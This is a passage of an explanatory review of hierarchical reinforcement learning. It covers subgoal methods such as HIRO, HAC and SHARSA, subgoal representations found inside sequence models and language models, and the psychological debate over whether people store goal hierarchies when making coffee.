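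The two sets of experiments may disagree partly because they used different tasks. In the 2019 experiments, the ant had to learn one task at a time, with goals that were just positions on the floor. Park's robots had to reach many different goals, and a goal could specify the positions of eight cubes. It's plausible that a single network can learn the first kind of behaviour but needs help with the second.

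The cube result also depends heavily on one of the five goals. The two-level imitator succeeded 84% of the time on that goal, but no more than 29% of the time on any other. The basic version of SHARSA succeeded 99% of the time on the same goal and almost never on the rest. Its overall score on the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew from 100 million steps to a billion. In the maze, the flat agent with long updates beat every hierarchical method at 100 million steps.

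### A vector or an entry in a list

A goal vector can describe far more targets than a list of options. A pair of coordinates, for example, can specify any point on the floor, while an agent with eight options can choose only among those eight. The low-level policy can also use what it learns about reaching one point to reach others nearby, whereas separate options each need their own training.

However, a goal vector can specify only what its coordinates measure. If they give the ant's position, the high-level policy can't specify that the ant should arrive facing north or take the left-hand route. An option can be any behaviour, including one that no particular destination would describe, such as backing away from an obstacle or keeping clear of an enemy.

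A larger space of goals also contains more bad ones. HIRO's goals include the positions of the ant's limbs, so the high-level policy can set a goal posture that the ant can't adopt. In the button puzzles, each button has only a few possible states, and a small change to a valid subgoal may make it invalid. SHARSA avoids most of these problems by proposing subgoals that resemble states in the data. When Park and colleagues instead trained the high-level policy to adjust its subgoals gradually towards higher values, performance was worse, especially on the puzzles.

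When the high-level policy chooses from a list, it can compare the value of every choice. The list can contain goals instead of behaviours. *Int-HRL* (Penzkofer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) used data on where human players looked to find seven subgoals in the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, including ladders, a rope, a key and a door. An agent that chose among these subgoals solved the room after about 450,000 training steps. Each subgoal is a fixed place on the screen, so the method needs rooms whose layout stays mostly the same.

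In the 2019 ant experiments, HIRO did better than an agent with five options, but this doesn't show which format is better. The options learned only from the task's reward, while HIRO's low-level policy was rewarded for every step towards its goal. Nachum and colleagues had already found in 2018 that none of their versions of option-critic learned to do the ant tasks reasonably well. They suspected that the task's reward alone wasn't enough to teach an ant to walk.

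Both agents in the 2019 comparison changed their choice after a fixed number of steps. A fixed interval can't shrink to a single step during training, as option-critic's options tend to, but it also ends regardless of the agent's situation. If HIRO's ant reaches its goal after six steps out of ten, it earns the most low-level reward by staying there for the other four. If it's one step short when the time runs out, the high-level policy may send it somewhere else. A learned ending can stop an option at a doorway, however long the ant takes to get there. HAC ends a subgoal either when the agent reaches it or after a maximum number of attempts.

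### A shove between two goals

Suppose HIRO's ant is heading for a goal 5 metres to the east. It has covered 2 metres, so its stored goal is +3, when something pushes it back 4 metres to −2. The usual update gives $2 + 3 - (-2) = 7$, so the stored goal becomes +7. Measured from −2, this is still the original target, and the ant sets off for it again.

This works well if the ant can still reach its goal. If the push has left it behind a wall, the low-level policy may keep driving it into the wall until the ten steps end, because only the high-level policy can choose a different goal. Allowing fewer steps per goal limits the time lost. Choosing a new goal at every step avoids the delay, which is why it helped Liu and Jing's HAC robot so much after random jumps.

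A relative goal is more fragile if the agent is switched off. Suppose someone carries the ant from 2 to −2 while it is off, and it restarts with its stored goal of +3 but no record of its last position. It will head for a point 3 metres east of where it now stands, which is +1 instead of +5. Storing the goal as a position on the map would prevent this, provided the ant can still tell where it is.

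A shove during training also affects the relabelled records. HAC treats the place where the ant ended up as the goal, so it may credit the low-level policy with reaching a place the ant reached only because it was pushed. HIRO is less prone to this error because it picks the goal that best explains the ant's own actions, but the record still includes the reward and final position the push produced.

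SHARSA doesn't hold on to a subgoal, so a shove can't leave it pursuing an outdated one. But both of its policies imitate recorded behaviour, so if a shove put the robot in a situation unlike any in the data, SHARSA might not find a good subgoal or a good way to reach one. Park and colleagues didn't test this, because they deliberately left out test goals that might have required the robot to go beyond its data.

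## Subgoals found inside a model trained to predict actions

The designers of every agent so far built in a place to store the subgoal, whether an active option, a stack or a goal vector. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals in neural networks that had no such built-in place. They trained the networks only to predict what other agents would do next, and found that the networks had learned to represent those agents' subgoals. They then used these representations to learn tasks on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed.

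### Recordings of agents with hidden goals

The recorded agents visit coloured squares in a set order. One version of the task uses a 7-by-7 grid with eight colours and four walls. The other uses a simulated four-legged ant on a 4-by-4 floor with four colours and one wall. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode, so an agent also has to avoid the colours it doesn't need yet. The recordings contain observations and actions, but no rewards and no description of the task.

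For the ant, each colour is a subgoal. In the grid, each subgoal is one of four fixed pairs of colours, labelled here as A, B, C and D. Every training task consists of three subgoals, such as A-C-B or D-B-A. The test task, A-B-C-D-A-B, is twice as long, and none of its five transitions between subgoals occurs in training. The ant's test task also contains only new transitions.

The networks are sequence models, which predict the next item from everything that came before. The one for the grid is a small transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, and the one for the ant is a recurrent network. Representing subgoals should help them predict actions, though it is not required. If an agent is midway between red and blue, its earlier moves may show which one it is heading for, and therefore where it will go next.

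### Reading a subgoal and imposing one

Each layer of the network adds its output to the residual stream, a list of 256 numbers carried from layer to layer. In their first test, Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes on the grid model. These are simple classifiers that predict the recorded agent's current subgoal from the residual stream at one time step. In the early layers, the probes were right about 30% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing among the four subgoals. Accuracy rose to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. Some errors are unavoidable, because an agent's first moves towards red may be the same as its first moves towards green. The probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent's moves revealed more about where it was heading.

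A probe can find information that the network never uses. The second test therefore changed the residual stream to see whether the agent's behaviour would follow. For each subgoal $g$, the team trained a matrix $U^{(g)}$, called a linear controller, which changes the residual stream $e$ at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e$$

The team kept the network fixed and used the true subgoal labels to train the controllers, then switched the controllers on in the order the test task required. The network completed the test tasks with a high success rate, even though it had not been trained on these transitions.

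The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, while the probes worked from the middle to the end. This makes sense if the network needs several layers to turn "go to blue" into a movement of the ant's legs. Near the output, a probe can still read the subgoal, but too few layers remain for changing it to affect the movement.

### The metacontroller

The labels told the team which subgoals existed and when each one began. To do without them, Kobayashi and colleagues attached a second network, the metacontroller, to the middle of the first one, which they froze. At each time step, the metacontroller works as follows:

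1. An encoder proposes a controller code $\tilde{z}_t$, a list of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$ the encoder sets.
2. A switching unit sets a gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the old code the proposal replaces.
3. A decoder turns the resulting code $z_t$ into a matrix $U_t$, which changes the residual stream as in the steering test.
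4. The remaining layers of the frozen network produce the action.

The gate combines the codes by a weighted average:

$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde{z}_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

Suppose the code is a single number, currently 0.8, and the encoder's new candidate is −0.4. A gate of 0 keeps 0.8, and a gate of 1 replaces it with −0.4. A gate of 0.5 gives 0.2, which may not correspond to any subgoal. Even a gate held at $\beta_t = 0.1$ would lose the subgoal, because only 35% of the original code would be left after ten steps. The gate therefore has to stay almost shut while a subgoal lasts and open fully when it changes.

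This makes the gate a learned termination condition. An option's $\beta$ is the probability that the option ends, while $\beta_t$ is the fraction of the code that changes. The two are equivalent when the values are 0 and 1. The switching unit receives the current residual stream, a summary of the past and the current code. If the code stands for "go to blue", the unit can therefore learn to open the gate when the ant reaches blue.

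During training, the encoder also receives a summary of the whole recording, including what happens later, because the start of a trip often doesn't show where the agent is going. The switching unit doesn't get the summary, because it will later have to work without information about the future.

An encoder that knows the future could simply send the next move at every step. The metacontroller would then predict actions very well without learning any subgoals. To prevent this, the training objective includes a penalty on information:

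$$L = \sum_t \Big[ -\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the error in predicting the action $a_t$ from the observations $o_{1:t}$ and the codes. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution is from standard normal noise, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. For a code with one number, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty before weighting is $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. This is zero for pure noise, with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and about 3.8 for a precise code with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. On a trip of 60 steps with three subgoals, sending such a code at every step would give a total penalty of about 228, while sending one per subgoal would give about 11. At the other steps, the gate can stay shut and the encoder can propose pure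 noise, which adds no penalty.

After training, the gate was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it opened when the recorded agent moved on to its next subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the match as essentially perfect, although the metacontroller never received the labels and the objective has no term that encourages infrequent switching. This result required the weight $\alpha$ to be in a suitable range.

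The codes also kept some of their meaning in new situations. The team collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a given colour, then imposed them partway through trips in other layouts. The ant reached the chosen colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. For a transition that never occurred in training, success rose from 10% to 24%. The ant still failed most of the time, perhaps partly because the team had collected the codes from randomly sampled behaviour.

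### Why the first network has to stay frozen

When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the gate usually opened only once, at the start, and one code covered the whole episode. Option-critic tends to fail in the opposite way, with options that shrink to a single step. A network that can still change can presumably learn to produce an entire trip from one code, so a new code at each subgoal adds nothing. The frozen network already represents subgoals in a form that a fixed matrix can control, so one code per subgoal is an efficient way to predict a trip.

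The team checked this by varying $\alpha$ and plotting the information in the codes against the remaining prediction error. With the frozen network, a small increase in information greatly reduced the error at the point where the gate began to open at the true boundaries, so a wide range of $\alpha$ values led to this solution. Joint training showed no such drop.

In the grid version, both jointly trained networks started from scratch, so they also lacked pretraining. But in the ant version, the first network was pretrained and joint training still failed, so pretraining alone is not enough.

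### Reinforcement learning over codes

In the last stage, the agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the whole test task and nothing otherwise. The standard approach is to fine-tune the pretrained network by making the actions in successful episodes more likely. But when the network chose its own actions, it succeeded in only about one in a million episodes. Each method had a million episodes to learn from, so the expected number of successes during fine-tuning was about one, and fine-tuning failed to learn the task. The test was especially hard for this method because the network mostly reproduced sequences from its training data, where B never follows A.

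Kobayashi and colleagues call their alternative *internal reinforcement learning*. A new policy, which doesn't need information about the future, replaces the encoder and learns which codes to choose. Everything else stays frozen. The network acts under the chosen code until the gate opens, and then the policy chooses again. This is call-and-return execution, with the pretrained network treated as part of the environment.

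The grid's test task then takes about six decisions. If each code picked one of the four subgoals at random and always achieved it, the correct sequence would come up once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ tries. Real codes are less reliable, but this shows roughly how much smaller the search becomes.

Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate on both tasks, while three other hierarchical methods failed to do so within the million episodes. One was CompILE, an earlier method that had to be adapted to this setting. It also divides unlabelled recordings into segments, but doesn't use a pretrained network's internal representations. Another was the jointly trained metacontroller, whose success rate stayed close to zero.

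The third was a metacontroller trained with its gate always open, so it chose a new code at every step. Its success rate started fairly high but didn't improve. Better exploration accounted for much of HIRO's advantage in the 2019 ant experiments, but here an agent that explored well enough to find rewards still didn't learn from them.

The likely problem is credit assignment. The policy chooses each code by adding random noise $\varepsilon$ to a mean $\mu(s)$, where $s$ is the history so far. After an episode with final reward $r$ and $M$ decisions, it changes its parameters $\phi$ in the direction

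$$r \sum_{m=1}^{M} \varepsilon_m \nabla_\phi\, \mu(s_m)$$

Training shifts the policy's mean in the direction of noise that came before a success. With six decisions, it credits only six noise samples for that success, but with the gate always open it can credit up to 100 in the grid and 500 in the ant task, many of which probably had nothing to do with the success.

### Limits of the method

Because the gate is frozen, training on the reward can't shorten the codes to single steps, but it also can't teach the agent to reconsider a subgoal. The gate learned when the recorded agents moved on to their next subgoal, and they rarely turned back halfway, so it had little training in opening when something blocks the way to blue. The interruption rule of Sutton and colleagues would drop the subgoal as soon as another had a higher value, but the gate doesn't compare values.

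The metacontroller also needs good demonstrations. The first network still formed useful representations when the recorded agents made some random moves, but the metacontroller found subgoals more easily the closer the recordings were to optimal behaviour.

The networks had only a few layers, and the researchers built the tasks from a short list of repeated subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues say the results should be interpreted cautiously for this reason, and suggest language-model reasoning as a next step. No one seems to have published a test of the metacontroller on a large language model yet.

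Two papers use related ideas. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to change a language model's residual stream, but the policy makes a new choice at each token instead of holding one over many steps. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to reasoning done in hidden vectors instead of words. The model learns when to stop and spends more steps on harder problems, but stopping ends the whole reasoning process, not a single subgoal within it.

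### What holds a subgoal in a language model

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual formulation, in which each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The reward usually comes only at the end.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for subgoals in a 32-billion-parameter model that writes code. Each prompt listed two to four subtasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. The team found that the combined output of 122 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens, represented the next subtask. To read this output, they inserted it into a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was being performed. When they used the output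 from three tokens before the model began writing the subtask, more than 90% of the answers were at least partly right.

Moving the output from a Python program into a C++ one usually made the model carry out the same subtask in C++. Like a controller code, the output therefore represents what to do separately from how to write it.

The representation also remained recognisable while the model wrote the subtask, but faded towards the end. Its persistence is puzzling because a transformer has no equivalent of $z_{t-1}$. Passing information from one token to a later one uses up a layer, so the model runs out of layers if it keeps passing a subgoal along.

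Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model frequently rereads the task description, compares it with the code written so far, and determines what remains, rather than carrying the subgoal forward. When they changed what the heads read from the task description halfway through a subtask, the model switched to a different subtask, which supports this account. Heads other than those 122 also contribute. Blocking the 122 from reading the task description had little effect, and performance fell sharply only when the team blocked 250.

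If this account is right, the text is the lasting record of the goal. The model would then be more like Dietterich's taxi, which can rebuild its stack of subtasks from the passenger's location, than like an agent that stores a code for its goal.

A language model can also pursue a subgoal that serves no purpose. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on a version of the key task in which it could see the whole grid. The model succeeded every time when it needed the key to open a door. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes had a key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

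Arghal and colleagues could also decode plans of several moves from the model's activations. The activations contained more information about later moves before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that how far ahead language models plan internally seems to depend on the task. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise reports that signs of planning for later tokens appear only in certain tasks, not in general text. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used path-finding tasks on networks to measure how many steps models could plan without writing them down. Fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to plan five steps ahead, and GPT-5.4 managed seven after seeing a few examples. Models may therefore need to write down longer plans.

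### Skills first, strategy later

Further training can change how a language model organises its reasoning. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared four ordinary models with versions trained for reasoning. They fitted a statistical model in which each sentence of reasoning belongs to one of a few hidden states. In all four pairs, the reasoning model moved between states in a more structured way.

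Despite the paper's title, the evidence that the states last longer is mixed. In one pair, the probability of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next rose from 0.70 to 0.82, which corresponds to an increase in the average stay from about 3.3 to 5.6 sentences. The probability rose from 0.74 to 0.79 in another pair and barely changed in the other two.

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked models during reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems. They divided the models' tokens into planning tokens, which belong to phrases such as "let's try a different approach", and execution tokens, such as those in calculations. To find planning phrases, they collected sequences of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared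 in the most solutions.

Training typically had two overlapping phases. At first, the models' predictions of execution tokens quickly became more certain, which suggests they were consolidating low-level skills. Later, the models used more varied planning phrases, and their answers became longer and more accurate. Strategic errors also fell more than other errors. In some stronger models the first phase was short or absent, presumably because they could already calculate reliably.

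These results led Wang and colleagues to develop HICRA, which gives planning tokens extra credit. In the standard method, GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage $A$, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. HICRA changes the advantage of planning tokens to $A + 0.2\,|A|$. For these tokens, an advantage of 0.5 becomes 0.6 and one of −0.5 becomes −0.4, so training penalizes the model less for trying new strategies.

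HICRA usually scored higher than GRPO. For example, it raised the score of the base version of Qwen3-4B on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 24.9% to 31.0%. The gains were less consistent for Llama-3.1-8B, which did slightly worse on two of six benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B, an existing method called ORZ equalled HICRA on four of six benchmarks and beat it on a fifth.

Wang and colleagues describe a hierarchy of phrases. A phrase such as "Let's try a different approach" can redirect many later steps, much as choosing an option does. But their method doesn't identify which subgoal the model is pursuing or when that subgoal ends, and a model could learn to write such phrases more often without planning any better. The improvement in accuracy and the larger fall in strategic errors make that less likely but don't rule it out.

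## Making coffee and the question of a stored goal hierarchy

Kobayashi and colleagues found subgoals in networks that had no built-in place to store them. Some twenty years earlier, psychologists had argued over a similar question about people, namely whether the brain stores a hierarchy of goals when someone makes a cup of coffee or the behaviour only looks as if it does.

The argument goes back to the psychologist Karl Lashley, who in 1951 criticised the theory that behaviour is a chain in which each action triggers the next. The same action occurs in many contexts, so it isn't enough to determine the next one. After putting down a spoon, for example, a person might reach for the cream or pick up the cup and drink. Lashley concluded that people must also represent the sequence as a whole, in what psychologists later called a schema.

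In 1960, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed that action sequences could be built from test-operate-test-exit loops. Someone hammering a nail tests whether it sticks up, hits it if it does, tests again, and stops when the nail is flush. The test is the loop's termination condition. The "operate" step can contain smaller loops, such as one for lifting the hammer and one for striking.

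### A hierarchy of schemas and goals

In 2000, Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice turned this idea into a working model of making instant coffee. Their model is a layered network of units. Some units stand for schemas, which are familiar routines such as adding sugar from a packet, and others stand for the goals that those schemas achieve. Simple actions such as picking something up are at the bottom.

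Every schema has an activation level. It goes up when a schema higher in the hierarchy calls for it or when a suitable object is in view, and down when a rival schema is active. The model selects a schema once its activation is high enough. If "make coffee" is active and the next goal is to add sugar, the packet schema and the bowl schema both gain activation because either can achieve that goal. If the bowl is in plain view, its schema gains more, suppresses the packet schema, and starts to activate its own steps.

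Two rules keep the steps in order in Cooper and Shallice's model. A schema receives activation from above only when the steps that must come before it are complete, and schemas above the bottom level stay active until all their subgoals have been achieved. Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, object that the model doesn't explain how the brain would check either condition. Cooper and Shallice stipulated that these checks happen, so they assumed an important part of what the model is meant to explain.

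Cooper and Shallice compared the model's mistakes with the behaviour of people with action disorganisation syndrome, a condition that can follow brain damage and disrupts everyday tasks. A patient may leave out the sugar, try to pour cream from an unopened carton, or stir with the wrong object. The model left out steps when Cooper and Shallice weakened the influence of higher schemas on lower ones, and repeated steps when they weakened the competition between schemas.

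### A network with no goal units

Botvinick and Plaut wanted to know whether a model could manage the same task without any units for schemas or goals. They used a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own internal activity back to itself at the next step. The input $x_t$ describes the object the network is looking at and the object it is holding. The network's internal state $h_t$ is a list of 50 numbers:

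$$h_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

Here $W$ and $U$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. Another set of weights turns $h_t$ into activations for 19 possible actions, such as "pour", "stir" and "look at the spoon". The network performs the action with the highest activation, which may change what it sees or holds, and the cycle starts again. The network's only memory of earlier steps is $h_{t-1}$.

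Botvinick and Plaut trained the network to predict the next action in correct sequences, as Kobayashi and colleagues did with theirs. The sequences covered four ways to make coffee, with the cream before or after the sugar and the sugar from a packet or a bowl, and two ways to make tea. One version of the coffee task took 37 steps. The network also trained on 267 single-step examples of what a person might plausibly do with the objects in front of them. It made no mistakes in 300 test runs.

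Choosing the next action is hardest between subtasks. When the network has just stirred in the cream, its input shows a cup of light brown liquid and a spoon in hand, whether or not it has added sugar. It should look for the sugar if it hasn't added any, and otherwise put down the spoon and drink. Its internal state differs slightly between the two cases, and the difference lasts throughout the cream subtask, even though none of the steps for adding cream depend on it. Similarly, its state while adding sugar differs slightly between tea and coffee, although the actions are identical.

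This makes it easy for the network to learn variations on a routine. Botvinick and Plaut give the example of a waiter with three regular customers, who take zero, one and two spoonfuls of sugar. A designer building a hierarchy by hand has to choose between one sugar schema and several. A single schema can't vary the amount, while separate schemas don't capture how much the routines have in common. After retraining on all three orders, the recurrent network made each one correctly and used very similar internal states for the steps they shared.

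The network also learned something like a test-operate loop. It keeps sipping until the cup is empty, although no unit represents the goal of an empty cup.

### What noise does to the network

Botvinick and Plaut imitated distraction by adding a little random noise to the network's internal state after every step. Most of the errors came at the boundaries between subtasks, as people's slips tend to. They usually consisted of a whole subtask performed at the wrong time. The network might add sugar twice, skip it, or put cream in the tea.

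The network was more likely to add cream to tea when it had been trained more often on making coffee. The odds of this error were 0.02 when tea was five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two were equally common, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common. Diary studies of everyday slips show the same tendency to lapse from a rarer routine into a more common one. Noise pushes the network's state for "sugar added, making tea" towards the neighbouring state for "sugar added, making coffee", and a smaller push is enough to cause the error after more training on coffee.

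With more noise, the network's actions within subtasks also became disorganized. Researchers measure this in patients by counting actions outside any completed subtask. These made up about half of one patient's actions a month after the disorder began, and the proportion fell gradually as he recovered. In the network, the proportion rose gradually with the noise, from 1% at the lowest of five levels to 58% at the highest. By contrast, the behaviour of Cooper and Shallice's model changed abruptly when they weakened its top-down influence.

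In patients who make more errors overall, omissions make up a larger share of the errors. The recurrent network also reproduced this finding, which the schema model had missed. One reason is that a subtask takes several steps in a row, so a network that often strays from the sequence rarely finishes one. The other is that a badly corrupted state slightly resembles many different situations, so the network tends to select actions that are possible almost anywhere, such as picking things up and putting them down, over actions like opening a carton. The match is only approximate, since 77% of the network's errors at a moderate level of noise were omissions, compared with 30–40% in most studies of patients.

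### Interrupting people as they make coffee

In the recurrent network, an error at the end of a subtask often begins several steps earlier. The internal states for "sugar added" and "sugar not added" are furthest apart at the start and end of adding cream, and closest together in the middle, where the difference doesn't affect the next action. Noise in the middle can easily turn one state into the other, but the error doesn't appear until the cream has been added and the network has to choose what to do next.

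Botvinick and Plaut tested this by adding a large burst of noise at a single step. A burst in the middle of the subtask led to many errors at the next boundary, while the same burst at the end led to none. They predicted that people would show the same pattern, and they cite an experiment whose results matched.

In that experiment, 22 students each made 50 cups of instant coffee in about an hour. They added the coffee first, then cream and sugar in an order they varied from cup to cup, and stirred after each ingredient. On 80% of the cups, the experimenter called "Freeze!" and held up a subtraction problem, which the student had to solve before going back to the coffee. Half of these interruptions came in the middle of a subtask, just after the student had poured in the cream or sugar, and half came at the end, just after the student had stirred it in.

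An error meant reaching for an ingredient that was already in the cup, or reaching for the cup to hand it over when an ingredient was missing. Reaches that the student corrected partway also counted. The error rate was 4.0% after interruptions in the middle of a subtask and 0.9% after interruptions at the end. Students made no errors on the 270 cups they prepared without interruption.

Older theories of slips suggest the opposite result. The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason, who studied everyday errors, proposed that people make a brief attentional check at each boundary and slip when they fail to make it. If so, an interruption should do the most harm just before the check. The schema model makes no clear prediction. Noise in its record of completed goals could cause this kind of error, but nothing in the model makes that record more fragile in the middle of a subtask.

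The result rests on only 23 errors, all from seven of the 22 students, although each of the seven did worse after interruptions in the middle. The same pattern could also appear even if people stored their goals explicitly. A student who has finished stirring may already have decided what comes next, and may only need to remember that decision during the subtraction. A student stopped just after pouring may not have decided yet, and has to work out afterwards which ingredients are in the cup.

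### The case for explicit goals

Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, defended the traditional view that schemas and goals help cause behaviour and are not just a convenient way to describe it. Their best argument is that goals make behaviour flexible. In their 2000 model, a sugar packet and a sugar bowl are interchangeable because both are linked to the goal of adding sugar. If someone learned to use a sugar dispenser while making tea, a single new link to that goal would make the dispenser available for coffee too.

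The recurrent network also treats the packet and the bowl as interchangeable, but Botvinick and Plaut had trained it on both in the same situations. They mention an unpublished observation that such networks can sometimes swap equivalent sequences in combinations they have never seen, whereas an explicit goal guarantees by design that the sequences can be swapped.

*The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2013) recounts another objection, from Cooper and Shallice, that the network needed too much training for a change as small as adding a second spoonful of sugar. A person can follow an instruction to do this the first time. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* describes two experiments in which people adapted routine procedures to new circumstances quite readily, which suggests that they rely on more than learned associations between steps.

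Botvinick and Plaut's best argument is about learning. A model with explicit schemas needs a way to acquire them, and the versions that learn them must be given the start and end of each subtask. Yet people often seem to infer these boundaries from regularities in the sequence, which they can't know before they have learned it. A recurrent network learns the regularities directly, without marking the boundaries.

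They also doubt that every routine has a definite goal. It is hard to name the end state someone is trying to reach by taking a walk or playing the violin. Even when there is a goal, it may change with the circumstances, as when someone cleans the house more thoroughly because their mother is coming to visit.

Botvinick and Plaut replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006) that their critics had mistaken details of one implementation for matters of principle and had underestimated what recurrent networks can do. But they agreed with Cooper and Shallice that two interacting systems control action, one for habits and one for pursuing goals, and presented their network as a model of the habit system. They had already accepted in 2004 that people sometimes use explicit goals. The two sides still disagreed about whether a well-practised routine needs them.

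### Goals that matter less with practice

Cooper and colleagues later combined the two approaches. They kept the recurrent network and added 18 goal units at three levels, from "make coffee" through "add sugar" to "open". At each step the network chooses an action and predicts its next goals, and it can feed those predictions back as input. During half of the training, the researchers switched off the goal inputs after the first step, so the network also had to learn to work without them.

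After 5,000 rounds of training, the network made a whole drink on about 50% of attempts when given the goal only at the start, and on more than 95% when the researchers supplied the correct goals and subgoals at every step. After 40,000 rounds, it succeeded 95% of the time with the goal given only once. Explicit subgoals therefore helped a lot early in training but were almost unnecessary once the network had learned the routine, which fits the everyday experience that new tasks take more attention than familiar ones.

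A network that fed its own predicted goals back to itself did worse on whole drinks than one with no goal input after the first step, even after 100,000 rounds of training (92% against 99%). Once the coffee is in the cup, either cream or sugar may come next, so the network predicts each with a strength of about 0.5. Feeding that prediction back gives the network two half-active goals, and an explicit goal is useful for control only if some mechanism selects one of the alternatives. Kobayashi and colleagues' metacontroller avoids a similar problem by keeping its gate either nearly shut or fully open.

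Botvinick later used explicit subgoals to explain deliberate planning. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (Botvinick and Weinstein, 2014) describes human planning in terms of the options framework, with a separate reward for reaching each option's subgoal.

### Progress towards a goal in the mouse brain

Behaviour and simulations can't show directly how a brain stores its place in a sequence. El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, studied this in the medial frontal cortex of mice. Each mouse had to visit four rewarded locations in a small maze in a fixed order, then start again from the first. The locations changed between tasks, but the four-step loop stayed the same. After practising many tasks, the mice could infer on the first trial of a new one that the fourth location led back to the first, a trip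 they had never been rewarded for in that task.

Most of the neurons tracked how far the mouse had got towards its next goal. A neuron that fired halfway there did so whether the route was long or short, so it tracked progress rather than distance or time. El-Gaby and colleagues found no explicit signal for progress through the whole loop of four goals. Instead, some of the progress neurons also fired at a fixed lag, measured in stages of the task, after a particular step such as a visit to a certain place. Together, these neurons held the sequence of steps still to come.

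The mouse results give some support to each side of the coffee debate. The neurons represent progress towards a goal in a form that carries over to new places, which is the kind of flexibility Cooper and Shallice wanted from explicit goals. Botvinick and Plaut trained their network on six fixed sequences, which did not require this flexibility. But the mice kept track of their place in the loop through the combined activity of many cells, with no single unit controlling the sequence, and a recurrent network might learn a similar code if it trained on enough tasks of this kind.

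The experiment can't show whether brains store a hierarchy, because the task's four goals were all on the same level, with nothing like "add sugar" inside "make coffee". Each goal also brought its own water reward, so a neuron that tracked progress towards a goal was also tracking progress towards a reward. In the coffee task, by contrast, opening the sugar packet brings no reward until someone drinks the coffee.

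## How people choose subgoals when they plan

Opening a sugar packet brings no reward in itself, but people still have to learn how to do it. A hierarchical agent learns such steps from an internal reward for reaching the subgoal. Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2009) proposed in *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations* that the brain learns them in much the same way, using something like options.

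Botvinick and colleagues started from the reward prediction error, the difference between how well things turn out and how well the learner expected them to. Many neuroscientists think that brief changes in dopamine release carry this signal. A brain that used options would also need a record of which option is active, a separate set of values for each option, and a second prediction error that measures progress towards the subgoal. Botvinick and colleagues suggested that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex keeps the record and the orbitofrontal cortex holds the values.

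They call the reward for a subgoal pseudo-reward and, like Dietterich, keep it separate from the reward for the task. Someone who gets pseudo-reward for adding cream learns to pour it well, but has no reason to add cream to everything.

If people use options, old options should sometimes make their planning worse. Luchins showed in 1942 that people were worse at solving word problems if they had first practised on problems that needed a different strategy. Botvinick and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated agent that moved between four rooms. When they opened a shortcut between two of the rooms, an agent with only primitive actions usually learned to use it, taking 9.7 steps on average. An agent that also had options for reaching the doorways kept going through the doorways and took 11.8 steps.

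### A package that jumps

Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, looked directly for the second prediction error. Participants used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then to a house. On some trips, the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it. Some of these jumps changed the distance to the package but not the total distance to the house via the package.

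A flat agent should be indifferent to such a jump, because the delivery will take just as long. A hierarchical agent should register a change for the worse if the package is now further away. Its subgoal prediction error is

$$\delta = \rho + \gamma V_o(s') - V_o(s)$$

where $\rho$ is the pseudo-reward, which is 1 on reaching the package and 0 before that. $V_o(s)$ is the value of state $s$ for the option of fetching the package, which in this model is $\gamma^n$ when the package is $n$ steps away.

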